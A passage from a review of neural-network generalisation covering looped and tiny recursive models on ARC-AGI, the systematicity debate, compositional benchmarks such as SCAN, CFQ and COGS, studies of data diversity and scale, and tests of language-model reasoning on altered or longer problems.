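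A year later, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) showed that convolutional networks could match or beat transformers on OOD images after some changes to their design. Attention therefore isn't necessary for this robustness, though details of the architecture still matter. They probably matter less here than in the string tasks, since many kinds of image model fall on the same line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy.

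### Networks that repeat their steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can't take more steps for a longer problem. A *looped* transformer applies the same layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the number of repetitions depends on the length of the problem, which provides the loop that RASP-L lacks. These models generalised better than the alternatives on addition, parity and copying. McLeish and colleagues also found that looping, together with Abacus and a connection that feeds the original sum back into every layer, raised accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%.

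Two small recursive models attracted wider attention in 2025 for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 27 million weights and two networks, one of which updates its state more often than the other. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), beating many commercial language models of the time.

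The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced the two networks with a single one of about 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer y and a list of working numbers z. It updates z several times using the puzzle x and the draft, then uses z to improve the draft:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times, then y ← f(y, z).

TRM repeats this cycle up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. TRM did better than HRM without HRM's two-level design, so that design can't have been essential.

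ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 by replacing parts of HRM one at a time. When it swapped the hierarchical network for an ordinary transformer of the same size, the model did nearly as well, whereas repeatedly refining the answer, especially during training, made a large difference. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that later analyses give most of the credit to the recurrence.

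The training procedure also contributed much of the performance. HRM and TRM were trained from scratch on the competition's tasks, including the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, and on many altered copies of those tasks. TRM also has a learned label for each task. When *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. Voting across the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points over a single attempt. The model reached most of its final accuracy after the first cycle of refinement.

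Having few weights therefore doesn't mean that these models can take on a new task with little compute. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training TRM for ARC-AGI-2 took more than 48 hours on four H100 processors, well beyond what the 2025 competition allowed. The original method also needs further training on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt an answer, because the puzzle has no learned label, whereas a language model can try the puzzle from its prompt alone.

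## Can networks combine familiar parts in new ways?

*Compositional generalisation* means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. People often do this with language. Someone who first sees the word "hedgehog" in "A hedgehog ate the cake" can also understand "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the hedgehog is the object instead of the subject. Critics have argued since the 1980s that nothing about neural networks ensures that they can do the same.

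### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn put the argument in its best-known form in 1988. Their target was *connectionism*, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units. In outline, they argued that:

1. Human thought is *systematic*. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This pattern is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of how the mind is built should explain it.
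3. A *classical* system, which builds thoughts out of symbols and operates on their structure, explains it, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same operation combines them.
4. The architecture of a network doesn't explain it, because one can wire a network to represent both thoughts or only one of them.

They concluded that the mind must have structured, symbol-like representations. A network might still implement a classical system, as a computer chip runs a program, but the symbols would then provide the explanation.

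The fourth premise is about what an architecture guarantees, so one network that understands both sentences doesn't refute it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe two common replies. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought possible. Others argued that people are less systematic than the first premise states.

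Aizawa replied that classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a machine that builds sentences from symbols. It can write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but its program blocks the three reversed sentences. (It would be enough to require that names appear in the order John, Mary, Jane.) Every sentence gets its meaning from its parts, yet the machine can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Adding recursion doesn't solve this. If the machine could put "not" in front of any sentence, it could write double and triple negations, but it still couldn't write the reversed sentences.

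Either side could add an assumption that rules out such lopsided systems. Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy, who had to add a special assumption to his Earth-centred model to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. In Copernicus's model, this follows directly.

Eponon and colleagues see current techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting as additions of the same kind. They conclude that networks fail to recombine familiar parts because of their architecture, and that scale won't fix this. This doesn't follow from Aizawa's argument. If neither kind of system guarantees systematicity, then lacking that guarantee is not a defect specific to networks. How a network behaves after training also depends on its data and inductive bias, so researchers have to test whether training produces systematic behaviour.

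### Three levels of systematicity

Hadley proposed three levels in 1994 for tests of whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to sort modern benchmarks.

- *Weak systematicity* means handling new sentences in which every word occupies a position it also had in training. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", a weakly systematic learner can handle "Mary loves John", because Mary has already been a subject and John an object.
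- *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences inside sentences, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John", but the words must still have had the same positions in simple training sentences.
- *Strong systematicity* also covers words in positions they never had in training. If Jane has only ever been an object, a strongly systematic learner can still understand "Jane loves John".

A learner can be weakly systematic by storing separate facts about each word as a subject and as an object, but to be strongly systematic it must treat "Jane" as the same word in both positions. Hadley considered strong systematicity closest to what people do, and found it in none of the networks he reviewed.

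### Recombining commands and questions

Lake and Baroni revived the debate in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands made from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the best-known test, "jump" appears in training only on its own, while the other verbs appear in many combinations. The network then has to translate commands such as "jump twice" and "run twice and jump".

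The best recurrent networks of the time got more than 99% right on a random sample of commands, but only about 1% on the "jump" test. When the test required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was about 20%. The random sample was an easy test, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that it requires only weak systematicity, because even with 98% of the commands held out, test commands without a conjunction appeared in the training data about eight times on average.

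The "jump" test is much closer to strong systematicity, though it doesn't involve recursion. But the training data also fit the rule that "jump" always stands alone, so the network succeeds only if it learns a different rule. Even a good score is hard to interpret. Bastings and colleagues showed in 2018 that simple modelling tricks work well on SCAN because the parts of the output depend little on one another.

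CFQ, which Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to practical use. A network has to turn questions, many of them about films, into database queries. For CFQ, the researchers also devised a measure of how much recombination a test requires. *Atoms* are the basic elements, such as "direct" or the name of a film, and *compounds* are combinations of them. If item k makes up a share p_k of the training data and q_k of the test data, the divergence is

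D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α).

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two datasets have no items in common. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound appears in training at all.

Suppose there are two verbs, "direct" and "produce", and two films, A and B. Half the training questions are about directing A and half about producing B, while the test questions are about directing B and producing A. Each verb and film is equally common in both sets, so the *atom divergence* is 0, but no combination appears in both, so the *compound divergence* is 1. If 10% of the questions in each set used the other set's combinations, the compound divergence would fall to about 0.15.

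Keysers and colleagues split CFQ so that individual parts had very similar frequencies in the training and test sets (low atom divergence), while the frequencies of their combinations differed as much as possible (high compound divergence). The LSTM and transformers they tested got about 98% of questions right on random splits but averaged less than 20% on these splits. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) object that such a split may not correspond to any meaningful difference in language, and that the same combination can still appear in both sets, only at different frequencies. They instead left chosen combinations out of training altogether.

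### New words in old structures, and new structures

In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

where the numbers refer to word positions, counting from 0. The formula means that x₁ is a cat and that it is the agent of x₂, an event of smiling. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. An answer counts only if it matches the correct formula exactly.

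Most of the cases are *lexical*, meaning that the test puts a familiar word in a structure that appeared in training only with other words. For example, "hedgehog" appears once in training, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. The other three cases are *structural*. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" appear in training only inside objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test puts them inside subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two test deeper nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Training includes up to two levels of nesting, and the test has three to twelve.

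Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two LSTMs on these data alone. All three scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. On the generalisation set, average accuracy was 35% for the transformer, 32% for the LSTM that read sentences in one direction, and 16% for the LSTM that read them in both. Accuracy varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, so chance again influenced which rule a network learned.

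Nearly all the successes were lexical, and accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it. A transformer five times as large did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each key word instead of one helped considerably, but only in lexical cases. With deeper nesting, 90.3% of the errors came from ending the formula too early, similar to the difficulty with longer sums. The networks failed even at three to five levels of nesting, which people can understand.

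*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes lexical generalisation as "smart template filling" and treats structural cases as the more thorough test. In 2023, Li and colleagues built SLOG, which adds 17 more structural cases. In one, models see questions such as "What did Emma eat?" in training and are tested on questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?" Transformers, including pretrained ones, reached only about 41% on SLOG, while a parser with built-in sentence structure reached about 71%.

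The format of the answers explains part of the failure. In the COGS training data, phrases like "on the plate" always come late in the sentence, so the networks never have to write that part of the formula first or connect it to a low-numbered word. In 2023, Wu and colleagues varied the positions of these phrases by adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front. Accuracy on phrases inside subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. Networks also scored much better on the structural tests in *ReCOGS*, their revised version of the dataset, which changes the formulas but not their meanings.

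Transformers can probably represent a solution. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) applies RASP, the language behind the RASP-L conjecture, to ReCOGS. It argues that a transformer should be able to reach high accuracy even in the structural cases, and that the problem is learning the solution.

### Practising recombination

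Lake and Baroni proposed a way to teach this skill in 2023, called *meta-learning for compositionality* (MLC). Ordinary training gives each word a fixed meaning, which a network can store in its weights. MLC instead trains a transformer on many short *episodes*, each with its own small language. An episode might include these examples:

- "dax" means red
- "lug" means blue
- "dax fep" means red red red.

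The network then has to translate "lug fep" as blue blue blue. In the next episode "dax" may mean green and "fep" may mean something else, so remembering old meanings doesn't help. To do well, the network has to work out the meanings from the examples in its input and combine them, which is a form of in-context learning.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task, in which they had to translate new instructions in an invented language after seeing 14 examples. The participants gave the answer the rules required about 80% of the time, and the MLC network did about as well. It also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol. The resemblance was partly deliberate, because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in the training answers. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, report that networks trained this way capture the variety of people's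 answers better than purely symbolic models do.

With suitable episodes, MLC also got about 99% or more right on SCAN's "jump" test and the lexical cases of COGS. But it failed on SCAN's longer action sequences and the structural cases of COGS, which it hadn't practised in the episodes. Each test language was new to the network but of the same kind as the training languages. The network therefore learned the kind of recombination it had practised, but this did not extend to other kinds.

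This limits what MLC shows about systematicity, but the result isn't trivial. People also have years of practice using new words, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics needed an example of an ordinary network that could use them. MLC is such an example when the new words appear in familiar structures.

### Can the training data support the answer?

If the training data don't indicate how to handle a new structure, a network's failure on it may be due more to the test than to the network. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data provide enough information for the generalisation it requires. They define this precisely using a simple learner that breaks an expression into parts and looks up each step in a table. The table records what each operation did with each kind of argument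 in training, and a training set is fair if it leaves no gaps in the table.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) applies this standard to COGS. The hedgehog case is fair because "the hedgehog" has the same logical form as "the cat", so an operation that joins a subject to a verb has already dealt with that form. "The cake on the table" has a different form, with two objects and a relation between them, and training never includes this form as a subject. All three structural cases in COGS are unfair by this standard.

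In 2019, Geiger and colleagues tested how well networks judge the logical relation between two sentences. Their datasets were difficult but provably fair, meaning that the training data contained enough information to support the generalisation being tested. Standard models still failed to generalise as required. Only models designed for the task did well, and even they weren't perfect.

Jabbar and colleagues (2025) take a stronger position and call the case with phrases inside subjects ill-posed. According to Moisio and colleagues, they support this with three findings:

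- A lexical case becomes harder if the test word no longer appears in the same contexts as other words of its class.
- The structural case becomes easier if some of the test sentences are added to the training set.
- Pretrained language models, which have already met the structure elsewhere, have no trouble with it.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these findings show only that the structural case is harder. They also note that Geiger and colleagues introduce their condition as sufficient for fairness but then call it a minimal requirement. If it were a requirement, nobody could expect a network to handle a new structure. People do this easily, for example when they read a sentence whose subject is a long clause of a form they have never seen. Moisio and colleagues accept, however, that the two nesting cases in COGS are practically impossible for these networks, because the correct outputs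 contain variable names that never occur in training.

The lookup table is a useful check on what the data establish without further assumptions, but it is too strict as a definition of a fair test, because a test of generalisation is meant to reveal the network's inductive bias when the data leave the answer open. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, since adult readers already know many kinds of subject, while the COGS networks learn from about 24,000 artificial sentences. Moisio and colleagues raised accuracy on the disputed case above 90% by training on more kinds of noun phrase. This shows that richer data can support the generalisation, but not that the original data did.

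### Behaviour and representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about mental representations, whereas SCAN, CFQ and COGS measure behaviour. Vegner and colleagues argue that many researchers confuse the two. A network can answer correctly by using a shortcut that the test didn't rule out. It can also represent the parts of a problem separately and still fail because a later stage of the network doesn't use that information.

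In 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems built by recombining hidden variables. The transformer did well on in-distribution problems but failed on out-of-distribution ones, even though the researchers could recover the hidden variables from its internal activity. It generalised systematically only when they added another network that took the recovered variables as input.

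Researchers often look for representations by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activity. For instance, they have used probes to recover the board state from a transformer trained on the game Othello. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Changing the activity and observing the effect on the network's answer provides stronger evidence, as when Li and Webb switched a transformer from one pattern to another.

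Vegner and colleagues find the evidence on transformers mixed. Researchers have identified patterns of activity in large language models that link entities to one another. These patterns might be a mechanism for systematicity, but the experiments didn't test sentences with subject and object swapped. On the negative side, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but its implied street map contained impossible roads, and it produced far fewer valid routes when the researchers forced it to take detours.

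### Has the gap with people narrowed?

Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a gap in compositionality remains between networks and people, but it is "smaller than ever before". They point out that language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination that probably never occurred in training. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, generated had a syntactic structure that appeared in no training sentence. Models usually follow the rules of syntax in new text.

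Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or struggle to combine many properties. A change in capitalisation or spelling can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. People aren't perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models judge an argument's logic partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

Griffiths and colleagues describe some of this evidence as anecdotal. A striking poem shows that a model can combine two familiar things, but not how reliably it does so. They attribute much of the success to scale and to training that rewards recombination, and accept that new architectures alone didn't solve the problem.

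Large language models are also hard to place on Hadley's scale, because outsiders usually can't check which positions a word appeared in during training. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves.

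## Which conditions make recombination succeed?

Studies of recombination often reach opposite results with similar networks, partly because many of them use a single split into training and test data, and these splits differ in ways that nobody measured. Several recent experiments instead vary one property of the training data at a time.

### Different sequences, same function

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. Each prompt gave the functions and the string, and the test used sequences that never occurred in training. *Direct* models trained only on the final outputs. *Step-by-step* models also trained on the result after each function, much like a chain of thought.

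Two different sequences of functions can amount to the same function, which Pruthi and colleagues call *composition equivalence*. Their functions include "sort", which puts letters in alphabetical order, "filter", which keeps only the vowels, and "mode", which returns the most frequent letter (or the alphabetically first, if there is a tie). Applied to "banana", the order filter, mode, sort gives "aaa", then "a", then "a". The order mode, sort, filter gives "a" at every step. The two sequences agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. On "banner", the first gives "a", but the second gives an empty string because filter removes the "n" that mode returns.

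If one of these sequences is in the training data and the other in the test, a model can often get the test sequence right by reusing a function it already knows. Pruthi and colleagues measure how common this is with

δ = (test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (all test sequences).

If 100 of 400 test sequences have an equivalent in training, δ is 0.25. To find equivalents, the researchers ran every sequence on 1,000 random inputs and linked any two whose outputs matched at least 1% of the time. They chose this low threshold so that a δ of zero would rule out even weak overlap. The table shows how direct models did on sequences of six functions.

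| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The result depends on what counts as equivalent. When sequences had to match on at least 95% of inputs to count as equivalent, instead of 1%, direct models scored 84% even when no test sequence had an equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to weaker overlaps that the stricter threshold misses. The score fits that explanation, because a model could reach 84% without composing anything if it copied a training function that matched on just under 95% of inputs.

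A second dataset avoids the problem. Its six functions are random letter substitutions, such as a → q and b → d, and no two sequences of them give the same results. Direct models scored exactly 0% on new sequences, whether these had two functions or six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. The researchers then padded the sequences with an "identity" function that changes nothing. Moving it changes the sequence but not its result, and direct models became nearly perfect too. Training had to include at least four or five of the seven versions of a sequence for them to get the others right.

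Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test sequence should count as new only if it produces a new function. This rule is sensible for measuring recombination and casts doubt on earlier successes of direct models, though it matters less to a user who only needs the right output.

### Positions and neighbours

*Module coverage* is the extent to which each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in the training and test data. For positions, Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

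D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j Σ_i q_ij · ln(q_ij / p_ij),

where k is the length of the sequences, and p_ij and q_ij are the shares of training and test sequences that have function i in position j. Suppose the first function is always either sort or filter. If it is sort in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences, the inner sum for this position is about 1.8. With 60% and 40% it is about 0.08. If a test sequence has a function where it never appeared in training, the measure is infinite.

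As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models did well on sequences about as long as those in training but often failed on much shorter or longer ones. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to coverage, because changing the number of functions also changed which ones appeared in each position.

Errors in step-by-step models can also go unnoticed when different steps lead to the same answer. The models often gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results when the functions were ones like sort and filter. This can't happen with letter substitutions, and there the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of steps.

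### A test with real programs

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect in Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights. The task, from a set of programming tests called LiveCodeBench, was to predict a program's output. They picked nine problems, each with six solutions by different programmers. The six programs do the same thing, often in different ways. The researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included four solutions to each of none, five or all nine of the problems, keeping the total amount of data the same.

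Accuracy rose substantially when training included other solutions to the tested problems, but hardly at all otherwise. Replacing the functions' names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just recognising names. Accuracy on a few problems improved even without the other solutions.

This suggests that a search for copied test items would miss some contamination, since the training data can contain the tested function in a different program. But nine problems are a small sample, and the programs differed in length, structure and libraries, so Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence alone explains the improvement.

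### More kinds of phrase

In language, a network may also need to see that phrases with different structures can play the same role. Moisio and colleagues use *type diversity* to mean the number of ways to build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the dog" count as one way to build a noun phrase, "a cat on a mat" as a second, and "a dog eating a bone" as a third. Adding more nouns doesn't raise the number.

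They tested this on the disputed case in COGS, the sentence-to-formula test. In that case, phrases like "the cake on the table" are objects in the training sentences and subjects in the test sentences. Each table row includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the disputed case |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2% |
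| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

In the first row, more data of the same kind didn't help. The verb tenses are also a useful check, because they add variety without adding new kinds of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues predicted that they would make little difference, and the four-point gain is well within the variation between training runs.

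In an earlier version of the experiment, phrases like "a dog eating a bone" raised accuracy to 32.0% when they appeared as both subjects and objects, but to just 0.2% when they appeared only as subjects. Seeing several kinds of phrase in both roles probably lets a network infer that noun phrases are interchangeable. Practice with long subjects is a less likely explanation, because the subject-only phrases provided that too.

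Moisio and colleagues compared new words and new structures more fairly, using variants of SCAN, a test of translating commands into actions. They made 120 training sets of similar size and held out a verb, a verb-phrase pattern and a pattern for ordering three phrases. For all three, accuracy was about 0% to 3% with little type diversity and reached 60% to 90% with more. New structures were therefore no harder than new words when both had similar diversity. The original COGS has up to about 400 words in a class but only three kinds of noun phrase, which may be why structures seemed so much harder there.

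Variety can also reduce accuracy when the amount of data is fixed. In one comparison, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns lowered accuracy on the held-out verb from 93% to 76%, probably because each pattern then had fewer examples. Type diversity also isn't always enough. On SLOG, a harder benchmark related to COGS, the changes raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, and some of this gain came from a different answer format. Accuracy on relative clauses inside subjects rose from 0% to just 1.8%.

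These results conflict with using compound divergence to measure difficulty. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ falls as the combinations in the training and test data become less alike, but in the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence. The test stayed the same while the training data gained structures that the test never uses, which made the two less alike. For example, if one combination makes up the whole test and half the training data, the divergence is about 0.07. If new structures reduce its share of the training data to a quarter, the divergence rises to 0.13, though the test is no harder.

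The CFQ result may still hold for CFQ, where higher divergence mostly meant that the test contained more unfamiliar combinations. But a single divergence score can't distinguish a harder test from richer training data.

### Colours and shapes

Variety and quantity also have different effects in vision. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. When each attribute had three possible values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on new ones.

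Accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% even when networks trained on four times as many pictures of the same combinations. But each value appeared in only one combination in this test. If every 3 was red and every red digit was a 3, more pictures couldn't have shown the network whether to name the digit or the colour. Training on more combinations did help. Networks that trained on under 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75%, accuracy on new combinations was 60% to 80%, and with more than 75% it passed 90% on most of the datasets. These scores are somewhat too high because the researchers used the test data to choose the best version of each network.

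The networks that did best had nearly *additive representations*, in which the list of numbers for a picture is close to the sum of one list for its colour and another for its shape:

r(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape).

Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations. For each number in the list, an additive rule adds one of ten colour values to one of ten shape values. Adding 1 to every colour value and subtracting 1 from every shape value leaves every sum unchanged, so only 19 of the 20 values are free. Nineteen well-chosen combinations are therefore enough to determine the rule, such as all ten shapes in red plus the circle in the nine other colours. If the red circle has the value 5, the red square 7 and the blue circle 6, the blue square must be 7 + 6 − 5 = 8.

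The choice of combinations matters because they have to link all the colours and shapes. Suppose five colours appear only with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes. Even all 50 of these combinations leave one value undetermined, so you can't work out from them what the rule gives when a colour from one group is paired with a shape from the other.

Uselis and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. If a network's representations are perfectly additive and the colour and shape lists are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value (20 of the 100) are enough to classify all the others correctly. In practice, the networks needed over 75% of the combinations before their representations became strongly additive, so most of the training data was needed to learn the additive form rather than the individual colours and shapes.

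Pretrained networks already have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. With two combinations for each value, they could identify some attributes from either network's representations with over 90% accuracy, but did worse on others. CLIP was better for colours and DINOv2 for shapes. Accuracy still improved for both networks when the classifier was trained on more combinations.

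### Can scale be enough?

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that increasing the amount of data and the size of the model is enough for ordinary networks to learn to recombine. The paper's first version had a bolder title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

In their main experiment, a task combines K modules out of a set of M, where each module is a table of weights Θ. The output for an input x is

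f(x) = Ω · ReLU( Σ_k z_k Θ_k x ),

where z_k is the strength of module k and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. A network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce f(x) for combinations of modules it hasn't trained on. Choosing 3 modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, while choosing 6 out of 32 gives about 906,000.

Networks did better on new tasks when they trained on more tasks, and the share of possible tasks they had to train on to succeed shrank as the number of possible tasks grew. Larger networks also did better if they trained on enough tasks, even though they had more capacity to memorise. When each task combined three of 16 modules, R² on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a set of examples.

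Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of units that grows in proportion to M, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially more. The general solution is therefore much smaller, which may be why training finds it, but they do not prove that training will find it.

Success also depended on which combinations were in the training data. Every module had to appear somewhere in training, which is called *compositional support*. The data also needed *connected support*, which means that no group of modules was kept entirely separate from the rest, as with the two separate groups of colours and shapes. Performance fell when either condition was not met. It also fell when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

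As in the vision experiments, networks that succeeded tended to have simple internal representations. The better a network did on new tasks, the more accurately a linear probe could recover the modules and their strengths from its activity. This correlation also held, though more weakly, for four image generators asked for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes. Some networks failed even when given the list of modules directly, because their deeper layers lost the information.

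### How far do the findings agree?

Much of the disagreement about whether more data helps comes from two meanings of "more data". Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues would call diversity. Uselis and colleagues added more pictures of the same combinations and found that this helped little. Increasing model size alone helps less. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that larger fine-tuned language models were no better, or even worse, at turning new combinations of phrases into formal queries. Larger models did better when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

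The results of Pruthi and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the scaling result. Redhardt and colleagues require every task to be a different function, so exact equivalences between tasks can't explain their networks' success. Those networks also answered directly, without intermediate steps. Models that answer directly can therefore learn some new functions made of known parts, even though such models scored zero on letter substitutions.

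The way the parts combine may explain the difference. Replacing one of six modules in a sum leaves the other five terms unchanged, while replacing one function in a chain changes the input to every later function. A theorem in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) is consistent with this explanation. It proves that a simplified model can combine two tasks with high probability if they depend on separate parts of the input, so that neither interferes with the other.

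Missing information probably doesn't explain the score of zero on letter substitutions. Here AB means "apply A, then B". Training examples of AC, BC and BD determine AD, because applying AC, undoing BC and then applying BD leaves AD. The same reasoning gave the value of the blue square. For sequences of two functions, training included 24 of the 30 possible pairs, so such triples were usually available, yet the direct models didn't find the rule. Models with 12 layers instead of 3 showed the same pattern.

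The number of combinations may still matter. Redhardt and colleagues' networks generalised only after training on many tasks, while Pruthi and colleagues used only six substitutions, which make at most 720 sequences of six. It is unknown whether direct models would learn to chain functions if they trained on hundreds of functions.

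## Do language models reason beyond their training data?

Most experiments on recombination use small networks and data that the researchers generated themselves. Large language models are harder to test because their training data are often undisclosed and may contain the test problems. Researchers therefore either look for problems that the data are unlikely to contain or train their own models on data they control.

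### Familiar problems with small changes

One way to test this is to change a familiar task but keep the skill it requires. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked language models to add numbers in base nine, among other tasks with altered rules. In base nine, 35 + 48 is 84, because 5 and 8 make one nine with 4 left over. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 and other models of the time did worse under the altered rules than the usual ones, though they still got some answers right. People who have only used base ten would probably make more mistakes too, so the lower scores don't prove that the models were only reciting.

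*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested language models on school arithmetic by turning word problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers or add an irrelevant remark. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem, and irrelevant remarks lowered it considerably. The effect of the remarks is harder to interpret, because nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also try to use one that doesn't.

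In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) used an even simpler problem. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Most of the leading models did much better on some versions than on others, though all versions had the same structure and difficulty. Many scored close to 0% despite high scores on standard benchmarks. Similar control problems ruled out difficulty reading the text or numbers as the cause.

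*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, did clearly better than ordinary ones. But the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two early examples, still fluctuated between versions. These tests are good evidence that a high benchmark score can hide unreliability on simple problems, but weak evidence about current models, because newer ones have replaced all those named here.

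### Problems that need more steps

Another kind of test keeps the rules the same but makes the problem longer. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and similar models on multiplication, among other tasks. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products, so 9 for three digits and 25 for five. The models' accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models matched pieces of calculations from their training data instead of following the whole procedure.

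Accuracy can also fall steeply on longer problems simply because there are more steps to get wrong. If a model gets each of N steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, that is 91% for 9 steps and 37% for 100. A model can therefore have low accuracy on long problems even when it has learned the procedure and only occasionally makes a mistake.

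In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

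On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds fell to zero accuracy on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below the token limit.

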